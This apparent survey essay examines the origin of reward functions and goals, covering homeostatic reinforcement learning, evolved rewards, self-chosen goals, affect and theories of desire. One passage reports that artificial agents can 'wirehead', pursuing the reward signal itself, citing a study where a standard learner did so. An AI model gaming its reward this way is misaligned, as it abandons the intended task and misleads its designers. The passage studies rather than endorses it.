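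### Hunger and curiosity

Psychologists call a motive extrinsic if it depends on a specific reward that follows the behaviour, and intrinsic if the animal does something for its own sake. The term "intrinsically motivated" goes back to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow about monkeys that worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any external reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one.

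Exploration was a problem for Clark Hull's influential theory, which traced all motives either to bodily needs or to things an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. Learned rewards also fade unless the original reward keeps following them, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps its appeal.

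Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in curiosity just as it built in hunger, and that intrinsic and extrinsic motives differ only in degree. The learning rule handles both kinds of reward in the same way, but eating contributed to ancestors' fitness fairly directly, while play contributed less directly.

The simulations support a slightly weaker conclusion. Singh and colleagues put novelty and the state of the boxes into the space of candidate rewards themselves, so the search only found how much weight to give each. Later work has widened the space. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) mutates the reward at each time step in the video game Pong. In *Habitats* (2026), every reward function is a computer program, and the programs evolve over generations while the environment and the training method stay fixed. A wider space leaves fewer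 choices to the researchers, though Singh and colleagues still had to decide what counted as fitness. Nobody has to decide this for animals, because their fitness depends on whether they leave offspring.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

The agent in the boxes experiment was either hungry or full, but real bodies have many needs that vary by degrees. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) object that traditional models define reward more or less arbitrarily. They propose deriving it from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar nearly constant. This approach, called homeostatic reinforcement learning, revives Hull's idea in mathematical form.

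Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body's state by the levels h₁, h₂ and so on of the quantities it regulates. Each level has a set point, h*₁, h*₂ and so on, which is its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points:

D(h) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how much large deviations count compared with small ones. If eating, drinking or anything else changes the body's state from h to h′, the reward is the reduction in drive:

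r = D(h) − D(h′)

In the simplest case, there is one quantity, such as stored energy, and the drive is simply its distance from the set point. Suppose a meal adds 30 units of energy.

| Set point | Level before meal | Level after meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 100 | 95 | 125 | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| 130 | 95 | 125 | 35 | 5 | +30 |

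The same meal rewards an animal at 60 and punishes one at 95, which would explain why animals eat when they are hungry and stop when they are full. The theory could also explain the rewards in the maze. If the animal is at least 10 units short of salt, and the cheese contains 10 units while the grapes contain none, the rewards are (10, 0). They would change once the animal had enough salt. But these predictions depend on the set point. If it is 130, as in the last row, an animal at 95 should keep eating.

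### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising deviations from the set point, as long as the animal discounts the future. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. The discounted total of the rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Collecting the terms for each D gives

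D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so if γ is less than 1, it can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted total of its future deviations, which is the sum in the second pair of brackets. The proof compares routes that all end at the set point.

Suppose an animal starts at 60 and its set point is 100. On one route, its level rises to 80, then to 100, and stays there for a step. On the other, it falls to 40 before rising to 80 and then 100. Without discounting, both routes give a total reward of 40, because the reward for recovering cancels the penalty for the fall. With γ at 0.9, the direct route gives 38 and the detour gives 32.2. Keramati and Gutkin see this as a reason for animals to discount, since otherwise an animal would be indifferent between the routes, even if the detour brought it close to death.

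The marathon runner's extra rewards were harmless because they cancelled out in the same way. Yoshida and colleagues also note that homeostatic rewards are connected to the mathematics of such extra rewards.

### How well the theory fits animals

Keramati and Gutkin try to avoid defining reward as whatever animals seek by starting from the body's stability, which scientists can observe. A physiologist who measures an animal's blood sugar can predict how much a meal will be worth to it before seeing what it chooses.

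Some of these predictions require a drive that grows faster than the distance from the set point. If the drive is the square of that distance and the set point is 100, a meal of 30 gives a reward of 1,500 at a level of 60 and 2,700 at a level of 40, so food becomes more rewarding as the animal gets hungrier. When there are several needs, suitable exponents also make a severe lack of one thing reduce the reward from others, which fits the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

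The theory can also explain why animals sometimes move away from a set point on purpose. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received a warning signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Warming in advance causes a small deviation early on but prevents a larger one later, so it increases the discounted total of the rewards.

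Other experiments are harder to explain on this view. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs, even though both reduced their need for water. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates what food and drink will do for the body from how they taste and feel, and calculates the reward from that estimate. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield accept that such findings have alternative explanations, but still think that some behaviour comes from liking alone.

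The reply saves the theory but weakens the connection between reward and need, since the animal now receives reward for whatever seems to meet the need. Artificial agents can exploit a similar gap by "wireheading", or pursuing the reward signal itself instead of the condition it is supposed to track. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found that a standard learner does this even with a homeostatic reward whose total has a provable upper limit.

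Overeating shows that the set point can be hard to identify. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by adding a bonus T to its reward. They show that if the drive is the squared distance from the set point, this is the same as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. For a meal of 30, a bonus of 1,800 has the same effect as moving the set point from 100 to 130. An experimenter who offered only this food in meals of this size could not tell whether the animal had a higher set point or was responding to the bonus. Testing it with bland food, which carries no bonus, would distinguish the two.

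### Where set points come from

If the set point determines the reward, we need to know why the set point is 100 and not 130. We can't learn this from the proof, because it works for any set point, including one at which the animal would die.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) holds that set points and similar parameters are not arbitrary, because the agent's survival and functioning depend on them. This is convincing for quantities with narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin mention that an organism cannot recover once its temperature passes 45°C, which rules out a set point of 50°C. But survival usually allows a range of values, and an animal might live well with energy reserves of either 100 or 130.

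Alternatively, the body may have no stored target. Settling-point theories hold that body weight, for example, stays steady where the processes that raise it balance those that lower it. Keramati and Gutkin answer that one can describe any such system with a drive function whose lowest point is where the processes balance. That seems mathematically right, but it doesn't explain why those processes balance at 100.

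Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determines the set points and the exponents in the drive function. One way to make this precise is to treat different set points as candidates in the search for the fittest reward. Suppose a lean season uses up 110 units of stored energy. Animals that store only 100 starve, while those that store 130 survive and breed. Where food never runs out, the lighter animals may do better because they can escape predators more easily. This would explain why one population has a set point of 130 and another 100. Biologists could test it by comparing the set points of populations that live through different winters.

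Selection explains the value of a set point only as far as that value affects fitness. If animals with set points of 128 and 130 do equally well, which one becomes more common may be a matter of chance. Hamidi and Deacon point out that evolutionary theory includes non-adaptive processes such as genetic drift, in which traits become more or less common by chance.

Many rewards have no obvious set point. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory doesn't yet cover social rewards or novelty, and that parents who sacrifice themselves for their young put reproduction ahead of their own stability. The search for the fittest reward works better for these cases because a reward only has to affect fitness, as the bird's reward for novelty does.

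Juechems and Summerfield doubt that evolution supplies the whole reward function. A hamburger may have little value to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous before an exam. They propose that people learn new set points for things such as money and social status. They cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when customers are plentiful. Their proposal comes close to the view that agents make their own goals.

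### Whether thermodynamics ends the regress

Hamidi and Deacon argue that these explanations form a regress. Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, homeostatic theories derive it from set points, and the set points come from evolution. They don't think evolution can end the regress. Natural selection needs organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so it can't explain how such organisms first arose. Evolution also has no goals to pass on.

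Hamidi and Deacon look for the answer in thermodynamics. According to the second law, order tends to break down unless something does work to maintain it. A candle flame uses energy to keep its shape, but only until it has burned the wax it depends on. They want to identify the simplest kind of system whose activity preserves the conditions it needs to continue.

Their model comes from Deacon's theory of autogenesis and combines two chemical processes. In one, molecules called catalysts speed up each other's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Either process alone would soon use up what it needs and stop. But if the first also produces the material for the container, a container will tend to form around the catalysts and keep them together. If the container is damaged, the catalysts can produce material to repair it. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this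 system succeeds or fails by its own standard, which is whether it persists, so no designer or observer has to impose one. They think the regress ends here because a system that maintains itself needs no other source for its goals.

This explanation goes deeper than an appeal to evolution alone, and physics is a reasonable place for an explanation to stop. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that it is incomplete. They think natural selection among patterns of brain activity might produce new reward functions within a single lifetime, but they have not shown how the kind of process they describe could lead to such selection. They regard their minimal kind of agency as necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency.

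A more serious difficulty is that the explanation becomes less specific as it gets deeper. The second law applies equally to animals with set points of 100 and 130, and to animals that seek cheese or grapes. At most, it helps explain why living things have rewards that keep them alive. To explain why two healthy animals have different rewards, we need details of their histories, such as how harsh the winters were and which foods were scarce.

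Even if we knew the complete history of how an animal's reward came about, we would not know what the animal wants. Suppose animals evolved a reward for salty food because salt was scarce. An animal that eats the cheese might be motivated to eat cheese, to get salt, to reduce its drive or to survive, and all four appear in the explanation of its reward. Hamidi and Deacon call survival and reproduction the terminal goal of a biological agent, and treat activities such as regulating its temperature as instrumental. This distinction describes how these activities help life continue. An animal that eats for the sake of eating still has eating as a terminal goal, even if the reward for eating evolved because it helped the animal's ancestors survive.

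## The view that agents make their own goals

Natural selection and bodily needs may explain why people value food and company, but they seem unlikely to explain why Bruce Masters visited 46,495 pubs, a world record in 2014. Gershman cites him and a man who cleaned three office windows in 9.14 seconds to illustrate how doggedly people pursue goals with no practical purpose. Some researchers think the agent itself supplies such goals by choosing what to count as a reward.

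An agent that can choose its own reward function needs some way to decide on one. It can't pick the function that would give it the most reward, because that function would make every state infinitely rewarding, and the agent would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

### Choosing among goals

In Gershman's model, each possible goal is a state, and its reward function gives 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The maze has two such goals, the cheese and the grapes. Once the agent has a goal, it learns to reach it in the usual way. The agent chooses which goal to pursue using a quantity that Gershman calls a subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own state, including what the agent has learned so far.

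Separating the two decisions makes learning easier because an agent that has settled on a goal has less to keep track of. It can also lead the agent to persist with a bad goal, as people often do.

Mathematically, any subjective function would do. Gershman prefers functions that meet five criteria:

- The agent should come to pursue a broad range of goals and not cycle among a few.
- It should widen this range efficiently, by choosing goals it can achieve now and moving on once it has achieved them.
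- It should be able to choose goals using calculations that it already needs for pursuing them.
- It should not be able to satisfy the function by deceiving itself, for example by finding everything rewarding.
- The function should not depend on awkward decisions about how to describe the situation, such as whether hunger is part of the state.

An agent that chose the goal with the highest value would not meet the first criterion, because discounting would lead it to keep choosing the nearest goal it could reach.

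### Expected prediction error

Gershman's own proposal is that agents choose goals by expected prediction error, which is roughly how much better things will go than the agent currently predicts. Let V be the return the agent can really expect from pursuing a goal, and V̂ its current estimate of that return. As in temporal-difference learning, the error at step t is

δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

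The expected prediction error, U, is the average value of the discounted sum δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … The first three terms of this sum are

R(s₀) + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)

γR(s₁) + γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)

γ²R(s₂) + γ³V̂(s₃) − γ²V̂(s₂)

The term γV̂(s₁) in the first line cancels −γV̂(s₁) in the second, γ²V̂(s₂) in the second cancels −γ²V̂(s₂) in the third, and so on. The last estimate has nothing to cancel it, but its discount shrinks towards zero as the sum continues, provided that the estimates themselves stay within some limit. That leaves the discounted rewards, whose average is V, minus the estimate at the start:

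U = V − V̂

The cancellation works only if the estimates stay the same while we add up the errors, so Gershman assumes they are fixed or change slowly.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent stops when it reaches its goal. Goal A is one step away, so its value is 0.9, and the agent estimates this correctly. Goal B is five steps away, so its value is about 0.6. The agent could now reach B reliably, but because of past failures it estimates B's value at only 0.2. An agent that maximised value would choose A, but one that maximises expected prediction error (U) chooses B, because U is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for B and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for A. As the agent learns about B, its estimate rises and U falls. Once the estimate reaches 0.6, U is zero for both goals, and the agent will look for one it has not yet mastered.

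This would be a strange way to live for an agent that had mastered everything, since it would no longer care which goal it reached. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture that gives a weight of α to value and 1 − α to expected prediction error:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

| Agent's estimate of B | Pull of B if α = 0 | Pull of B if α = 0.25 | Pull of A if α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
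| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

With α at 0.25, the agent pursues B until its estimate reaches 0.5, and then goes back to A.

The mixture also means that the agent would not benefit from deceiving itself. If it found everything rewarding, it would soon expect this, and its prediction errors would vanish. It could keep the errors large by learning slowly, but then it would reach fewer goals and lose value. Other researchers have built agents that seek errors of either sign, but these agents may spend a lot of time in situations that are worse than they expected. Gershman argues that his proposal meets each of the first four criteria, but only asserts that it meets the fifth.

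It is less clear how the agent could know that U is 0.4 for goal B. If it knew the true value was 0.6, it would have no reason to keep estimating 0.2, so it needs some other clue, such as how quickly it has been improving at similar goals. Gershman says the agent has to anticipate which goals will bring positive errors, but has not yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm.

### How well the proposal fits people

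Some of the evidence Gershman cites concerns how achievements lose their appeal. Lottery winners are not generally happier than other people, and they take less pleasure in everyday events. In a gambling experiment, people's recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they were from moment to moment. These findings suggest that pleasant surprises matter to people, but they are about how people feel about outcomes, not how they choose goals.

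People also like things to improve. Many prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one, even if the rising series pays less in total. Expected prediction error can explain this, because the errors on the way to a goal roughly track how fast its estimated value is rising.

The evidence about information is harder to interpret. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. This fits the theory, since people who overestimate how well things will go should expect bad surprises and avoid them. Pigeons, however, seek information that is of no use to them. In one experiment, they could choose an option that always delivered food or one that delivered it half the time. They preferred the second option if coloured lights showed in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the value of this option and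 so expected good surprises. But the theory can fit either result by assuming an overestimate or an underestimate, unless someone measures the estimates independently.

Experiments on children's play bear more directly on the choice of goals. Researchers attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that a child had to jump for them. When an adult told four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil, most took an easy one. When the adult suggested playing a game to get a pencil, they tended to jump for a high one. Gershman thinks they did this because a child learns more from a jump that might fail. That is plausible, but jumping may also just be fun. Other studies have found that people prefer tasks they are getting better at. This fits expected prediction error, but also older theories in which agents seek to improve their skills or predictions. Gershman accepts that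 new experiments are needed to test whether his theory can predict which goals people choose.

### Goals that emerge from feelings

Gershman's agent selects a goal and then pursues it. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the psychologist Shenhav proposes that people don't need to select goals. Theories of self-control explain how a woman writing a grant application keeps her mind on it, but they assume that this is her goal and don't explain why she is writing rather than eating a snack or going to the gym. Shenhav calls this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, the little person in the head who seemed to make the decisions in older theories.

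Shenhav's solution relies on affect, meaning feelings that vary in how good or bad they are and how arousing, including the mild feelings people have all day. Every situation a person can experience, remember or imagine comes with such feelings. The applicant may think of winning the grant, missing the deadline or reading the email that has just arrived. Each action she could take makes some of these situations more or less likely, and she does whatever seems likely to make her feel better or keep her from feeling worse. Situations that seem vivid, close or probable affect her more strongly. When she turns from the application to the email, we might say that her goal has changed. On Shenhav's theory, this only describes what happened, and the cause was a change in the feelings that came to mind.

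*The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports on a talk in which the speaker described early evidence from one of his students, who asked people to list their goals for the next day and say what they expected to happen if they did or didn't complete each one. How bad it would be not to complete a goal was a better predictor of what people pursued than how good it would be to complete it. This suggests that anticipated feelings matter, but it can't show that people do without goals, since the participants began by listing some.

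At the same talk, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether someone who works on reinforcement learning could simply say that the goal is to maximise affect. By Hadi's account, Shenhav partly agreed, because he too believes in a single kind of value. But he argued that standard reinforcement learning would require people to know the value of every possible action in advance, whereas on his theory they only need to predict how a few outcomes would feel. Cao replied that they might then need to know every possible outcome. Shenhav answered that people work only with the outcomes available to them at the time.

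His answer changes how an agent finds a good action, but not where value comes from. Reinforcement learning doesn't require omniscience either. Sorg's bird planned only a limited number of steps ahead. If an animal seeks cheese because cheese feels better than grapes, we still need to know why it feels better, just as we needed to know why the rewards were (10, 0). Shenhav lists several parts of this question as open, including how people learn which feelings go with which situations, and whether they seek the most positive feeling or try to maintain a set level. If they try to maintain a set level, the regress of set points would return. People also differ in the feelings they want. Some like elation and go skiing, while others like serenity and go hiking.

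Cao also asked whether people can be wrong about their feelings. According to Hadi, Shenhav thinks people can be wrong about what will happen to them but not about how something feels at the time. If so, feelings don't have to match anything outside themselves, and we can't explain why cheese feels good to an animal by saying that the animal has correctly perceived how good the cheese is.

### Rewards that people grant themselves

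The psychiatrist Ainslie (2013) gives agents more control over reward than either of these theories does. He thinks that people can produce reward in their own minds, which he calls endogenous reward, without any event that the brain is built to find rewarding. For instance, a solitaire player makes the result matter to her by taking an interest in it, even though it need not predict food, money or praise.

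If she can reward herself at will, it is puzzling that she bothers to play. Ainslie answers that endogenous reward depends on an appetite, here suspense or curiosity, which she uses up when she takes the reward. She therefore has to ration the reward, and impatience makes this difficult. Experiments suggest that people and other animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. In the simplest version, a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay. Suppose she can have a small reward of 4 or wait four minutes longer for a reward of 10. Ten minutes before the small reward, it is worth 4/11, or 0.36, and the large one is worth 10/15, or 0.67, so she plans to wait. When the small reward is available immediately, it is worth 4 and the large one only 10/5, or 2, so she takes the small one. Exponential discounting, which standard reinforcement learning theory uses, never produces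 this reversal.

The rules of a game protect a player from her own impatience. They let her take the reward only on occasions she doesn't fully control, such as a lucky turn of the cards. If she cheats, she can claim a win immediately, but the game stops seeming important and later wins are worth less to her. Ainslie thinks the best occasions are surprising and singular (rare and distinct from other events). This would explain why a live match is more exciting than a recording of an old one, even for a viewer who doesn't know either result.

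Appetite can fade in two ways. A player gets bored after several games of solitaire in a row, but a rest restores her interest. A joke she has heard many times never recovers its first effect, because she has learned to anticipate it. Ainslie suggests that good music and literature last longer because they are too complex or subtle for anyone to anticipate completely. Ainslie and Gershman both hold that rewards wear out as people learn to predict them, but Gershman's agent responds by finding a new goal, whereas Ainslie's player can also wait for her appetite to return.

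Even serious projects may depend on endogenous reward. Someone who buys cheap tickets to a series of concerts may attend one she expects to dislike so that she can keep believing she found a bargain. Ainslie thinks that practical goals are especially good occasions for reward because success at them depends on the real world. So people have a reason not to notice how much of their reward comes from the pursuit itself, since a project they saw as a mere game would lose its importance.

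Ainslie draws many of his examples from everyday life and one from a novel, about a lonely accountant whose life revolves around a baseball game he plays with dice. He says his proposal is far less precise than existing models of external rewards. The two kinds of reward are also hard to separate when someone is working towards a practical goal. But the proposal helps explain why people could come to care about almost anything, such as how many pubs they have visited.

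A player can make a game out of any pattern of events, but she can't decide whether it will hold her interest. In Ainslie's example, an eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars to make the next turn of a card extremely important to her. She can't do it, because importance has to build up gradually. People also don't choose how quickly their appetites recover or how steeply they discount delay.

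### Whether learning can choose its own standard

Sripada, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that any agent that learns by reinforcement must have something like a reward function that it did not choose. He presented the argument at UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in 2026, as part of a case that such agents are not truly morally responsible for what they do. He says it is an open empirical question whether people are agents of this kind.

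Sripada starts from the structure of machine learning, in which a system adjusts its parameters and an objective function determines which adjustments count as improvements. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its value estimates and policy, and the reward function is the objective. An animal with rewards of (10, 0) can learn to turn towards the cheese, but it can't learn in the same way that its rewards should have been (0, 10). That change would make things worse by its current rewards, and without any rewards it would have no basis for preferring either pair.

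One might give the agent a second reward function that it uses to choose the first. For example, it might choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) according to which would keep it healthier. The agent can then revise its taste for cheese, but it has to take the importance of health as given. Adding a third function to evaluate the second would only repeat the problem.

Sripada considers several other ways an agent might make its own goals. A larger and more realistic environment gives the agent more to learn, but the reward function still has to come from somewhere else. Making some of its choices random only makes it less predictable. A more promising idea is to give it a formal aim, such as "do whatever morality requires", and let it work out the details. It might begin by deceiving others whenever this served its interests, and later conclude that deception is wrong. But an agent that began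 with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require could follow the same moral reasoning and understand the conclusion without being moved to act on it.

### An analogy with belief

People who start with different beliefs can often reach agreement if they see enough evidence. In Bayesian learning, which uses evidence to revise probabilities, a starting belief usually matters less as evidence accumulates, unless it was a probability of exactly 0 or 1. One might hope that agents who start with different reward functions would similarly converge on the right aims.

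Sripada replies that the analogy matches the wrong parts. The starting beliefs in Bayesian learning correspond to an agent's initial value estimates, because learning revises both. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy used to judge some beliefs better than others. One such standard is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a rain forecast, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain.

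Suppose it rains on 70% of days. A forecaster who always says 20% has an average score of 0.46, while one who always says 70% has an average of 0.21, the lowest possible. Forecasters who try to minimise their scores will therefore move towards 70% wherever they start. But a forecaster who tried to maximise her score would move towards 0%, which gives an average of 0.7. More evidence about the weather would only make her more certain that 0% was the best forecast for her purpose.

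This reply seems right. It leaves open whether some aims are correct, but it implies that an agent would need more than experience and its own reward function to find them.

### How people become attached to particular things

Sripada explains a fan's loyalty to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, through a process he calls reward attachment. Nobody is born with a reward function that includes the Lions, but people innately tend to find some things rewarding, such as spending time with their father and friends or watching displays of athletic skill. A child who repeatedly enjoys these things while watching the Lions may become attached to the team, and its wins then produce reward signals in their own right. A child with the same tendencies who grew up in another city might become attached to another team.

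When Sripada says that the reward function must exist before learning, he therefore means the innate basis for attachments, not a complete list of what the agent will value. This makes his argument more plausible, but the argument then implies less about particular motives. The innate basis may determine that a child will love some team without determining which one. Likewise, our two animals might have had the same innate basis and become attached to different foods.

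### Testing the argument on Gershman's agent

Gershman's agent can choose cheese or grapes as its goal, but it didn't choose the standard it uses to decide, which is expected prediction error, or the value of α. In Sripada's terms, expected prediction error is a higher-order reward, so the agent isn't the counterexample to Sripada's argument that it may seem to be. Gershman also accepts the argument's premise. He says learning differs from other changes, such as wear and tear, because it improves performance as measured by an objective function.

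Gershman also points out that we can describe any such agent in the ordinary way, with a single level of choice, by including enough about the agent in the state. If the state includes everything the agent has learned, we can say the agent has one fixed reward function, which rewards pleasant surprises. It then can't knowingly and competently choose a goal that it expects to surprise it less, just as the animal with rewards of (10, 0) can't knowingly and competently choose grapes.

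Sripada's argument therefore still holds, but the fixed standard in Gershman's model determines much less of what an animal pursues than rewards of (10, 0) do. Suppose two animals both seek pleasant surprises. One has mastered the route to the cheese but still underestimates its chances of reaching the grapes, while the other has mastered the route to the grapes but still underestimates its chances of reaching the cheese. With α at 0, the first will pursue the grapes and the second the cheese. They pursue different goals because of what they have already learned, whereas in the original maze the difference had to come from different reward numbers.

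We might still ask why an agent would seek pleasant surprises. An artificial agent may do so because an engineer found Gershman's criteria attractive. For people, the explanation probably has to come from evolution, which Gershman briefly appeals to when he says that creatures who enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive for long.

### Rewards that change in other ways

Sripada calls the reward function immutable only in the sense that an agent can't revise it by learning what is valuable. It can still change for other reasons. An engineer could change a reward of 10 in a program to 0. Addictive drugs alter the brain in ways that change how much people want them, and Gershman mentions that having a baby can radically change what a person finds rewarding. New parents may judge that their values have improved, but they are judging by their new values, and many other changes would also look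 good to the people who had undergone them.

An agent can even make such a change on purpose. Imagine a pill that would change an animal's rewards to (0, 10). If the animal understood this, it would normally refuse the pill, because afterwards it would stop looking for cheese. But if an experimenter offered it a huge meal of cheese for taking the pill, the animal might accept. It would then have knowingly changed its reward function, but only because doing so served the rewards it already had.

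Hunger is a less clear case. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) discusses an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then fed some of the rats until they were full. While the lever delivered no food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it delivered food again, the full rats ate some and soon stopped pressing. Their need for food had changed straight away, but they had to learn that food was worth less to them when they were full. Some apparent changes in reward may therefore be an animal learning about rewards that already depended on its bodily state.

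The hardest case for Sripada is one in which learning seems to create a new reward. Rigoli argues that this happens when an animal comes to want something that used to be only a sign of food. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats repeatedly saw a visual cue before receiving sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that caused sickness, and gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. The rats pressed the lever, which they should not have done if they wanted the cue only as a means to sugar water. Rigoli concludes that they had come to want the cue for its own sake.

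One could object that the rats' estimate of the cue's value was out of date, like the maze animal's estimate when the cheese arm is newly empty. Rigoli considers a version of this objection and thinks it too strict, because a learned reward has to begin as a value the animal has stored. But he also reports that such cues gradually stop motivating animals that keep encountering them without any innate reward. We would expect the same of an outdated estimate, although related research suggests that the cue might regain its power in a different setting.

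Even if Rigoli is right, the rats could not have learned to value the cue unless they had first valued sugar. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which treats reward signals as evidence of value, raises a similar problem for the idea that reward consists in achieving acquired goals. If people learned those goals, they must already have had something to aim at. Rigoli's account avoids this regress by starting with innate rewards, as Sripada's does. But in Rigoli's account a learned reward can outlast the one that produced it, so an adult animal may want things that its innate rewards no longer give it reason to pursue.

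## Theories of desire and the place of reward in them

Rigoli's rats pressed a lever for a cue that no longer led to anything they liked. Whether they wanted the cue depends partly on what was happening in their brains and partly on what counts as wanting, which philosophers disagree about.

Timothy Schroeder's entry *Desire* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) begins with Nora, who wants tea. She will probably make some, and she enjoys the thought of it, minds not having it, keeps thinking about it and judges it a good idea. Most theories identify desire with one of these signs and treat the others as common side effects. Holistic theories require only that enough of the signs be present, and some of their defenders assign desires by asking which desires would make the best sense of a creature's behaviour.

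### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The definition includes belief because otherwise a woman who is disposed to stutter would count as desiring to stutter.

Belief also helps identify the object of the desire. An animal that always turns left in the maze might want cheese, or might just have a habit of turning left. Suppose it watches an experimenter swap the two foods and then turns right. It did what it believed would get it cheese, so it wanted cheese. This definition does not involve reward. A reward function may explain how the animal acquired its disposition, but a creature that had the same disposition from birth and never learned anything would have the same desire.

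The philosopher Dennis Stampe objected to defining a desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about a certain result. He described a nervous tennis player whose belief that serving a certain way will make her double fault causes her to serve that way. She fits the definition, but she doesn't want to double fault. Some action theorists reply that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce actions, and causing double faults is not the function of her belief. The definition may also be too narrow, because people seem to want things that no action could bring about, such as never to have been born, though an action theorist can call these wishes rather than desires.

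Warren Quinn's example of Radioman has had more influence on the theories that involve reward. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it (Pober 2024, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*). Quinn thought that Radioman plainly has a disposition to turn on radios but no desire to do so. A defender of the action theory could insist that he has a desire, only a pointless one, so the example mostly shows that many people expect a desire to involve more than a disposition to act.

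### Desire as a tie to pleasure

Pleasure is one candidate for the missing element. Galen Strawson suggested that to desire that something be true is to be disposed to feel pleased on coming to believe it is true, and displeased on coming to believe it is not. On this view, a creature that could feel but had never been able to act could still have desires.

In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies raises a problem for Strawson's account, which is that some desires disappear when we learn whether they will be fulfilled. Charlotte once saw an unusual sport on television and wants to see it again, but part of its appeal is that she doesn't know whether she ever will. She would lose interest if she found out either way, so she has the desire without the disposition that Strawson describes. Smithies therefore defines desiring something as being disposed to feel pleasure in it when imagining it,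 or displeasure when imagining its absence. The stronger the feeling, the stronger the desire.

The object of the desire is whatever the pleasure is about. Someone whose toes tingle pleasantly at the thought of rain doesn't thereby want rain, because the pleasure is in the toes and isn't about rain.

Schroeder objects that mild depression seems to dull people's pleasures more than their desires. Smithies answers that a disposition to feel pleasure can be present but blocked. Barbara, for example, is too depressed to enjoy a game on TV in a bar, but she asks the bartender not to change the channel. Without the depression, his agreeing would have pleased her a little. This answer preserves the theory but makes it hard to say what would count as having lost the disposition.

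A hedonic theory can define desire without a reward function, but it must still explain why imagining cheese pleases one animal and not another. Carolyn Morillo identified pleasure with the brain's release of dopamine, which many scientists regard as a reward signal, so on her view whatever explains the reward signal would also explain pleasure. Schroeder's encyclopedia entry cites evidence against equating pleasure with dopamine release, including rats that still enjoyed tastes after losing their dopamine systems. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Peter Carruthers argues that pleasure represents adaptive value, which would suggest that evolution explains what pleases an animal.

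In *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire*, Carruthers (2025) also holds that the ordinary word "desire" covers goals and intentions as well as emotion-like wants, which are a different kind of mental state. If so, the action theory and the hedonic theory may each be roughly right about a different kind.

### Desire as an appearance of the good

A tradition that perhaps goes back to Socrates holds that to want something is to think it good. David Lewis showed that a standard form of decision theory leads to contradictions if a rational person desires each thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. The contradictions arise because, under the theory, she revises her beliefs and her desires in different ways when she gets new evidence.

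Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid Lewis's argument by treating a desire for something as an appearance that it is good, rather than a belief that it is. A person can believe that a trip to the dentist would be good without it seeming good to her the way lunch does. McCormack (2023) calls this view perceptualism and compares it with Alex Gregory's proposal that a desire to do something is a belief that one has a reason to do it. On T. M. Scanlon's attention-based account, someone desires a thing if her mind keeps returning to apparent reasons in favour of it.

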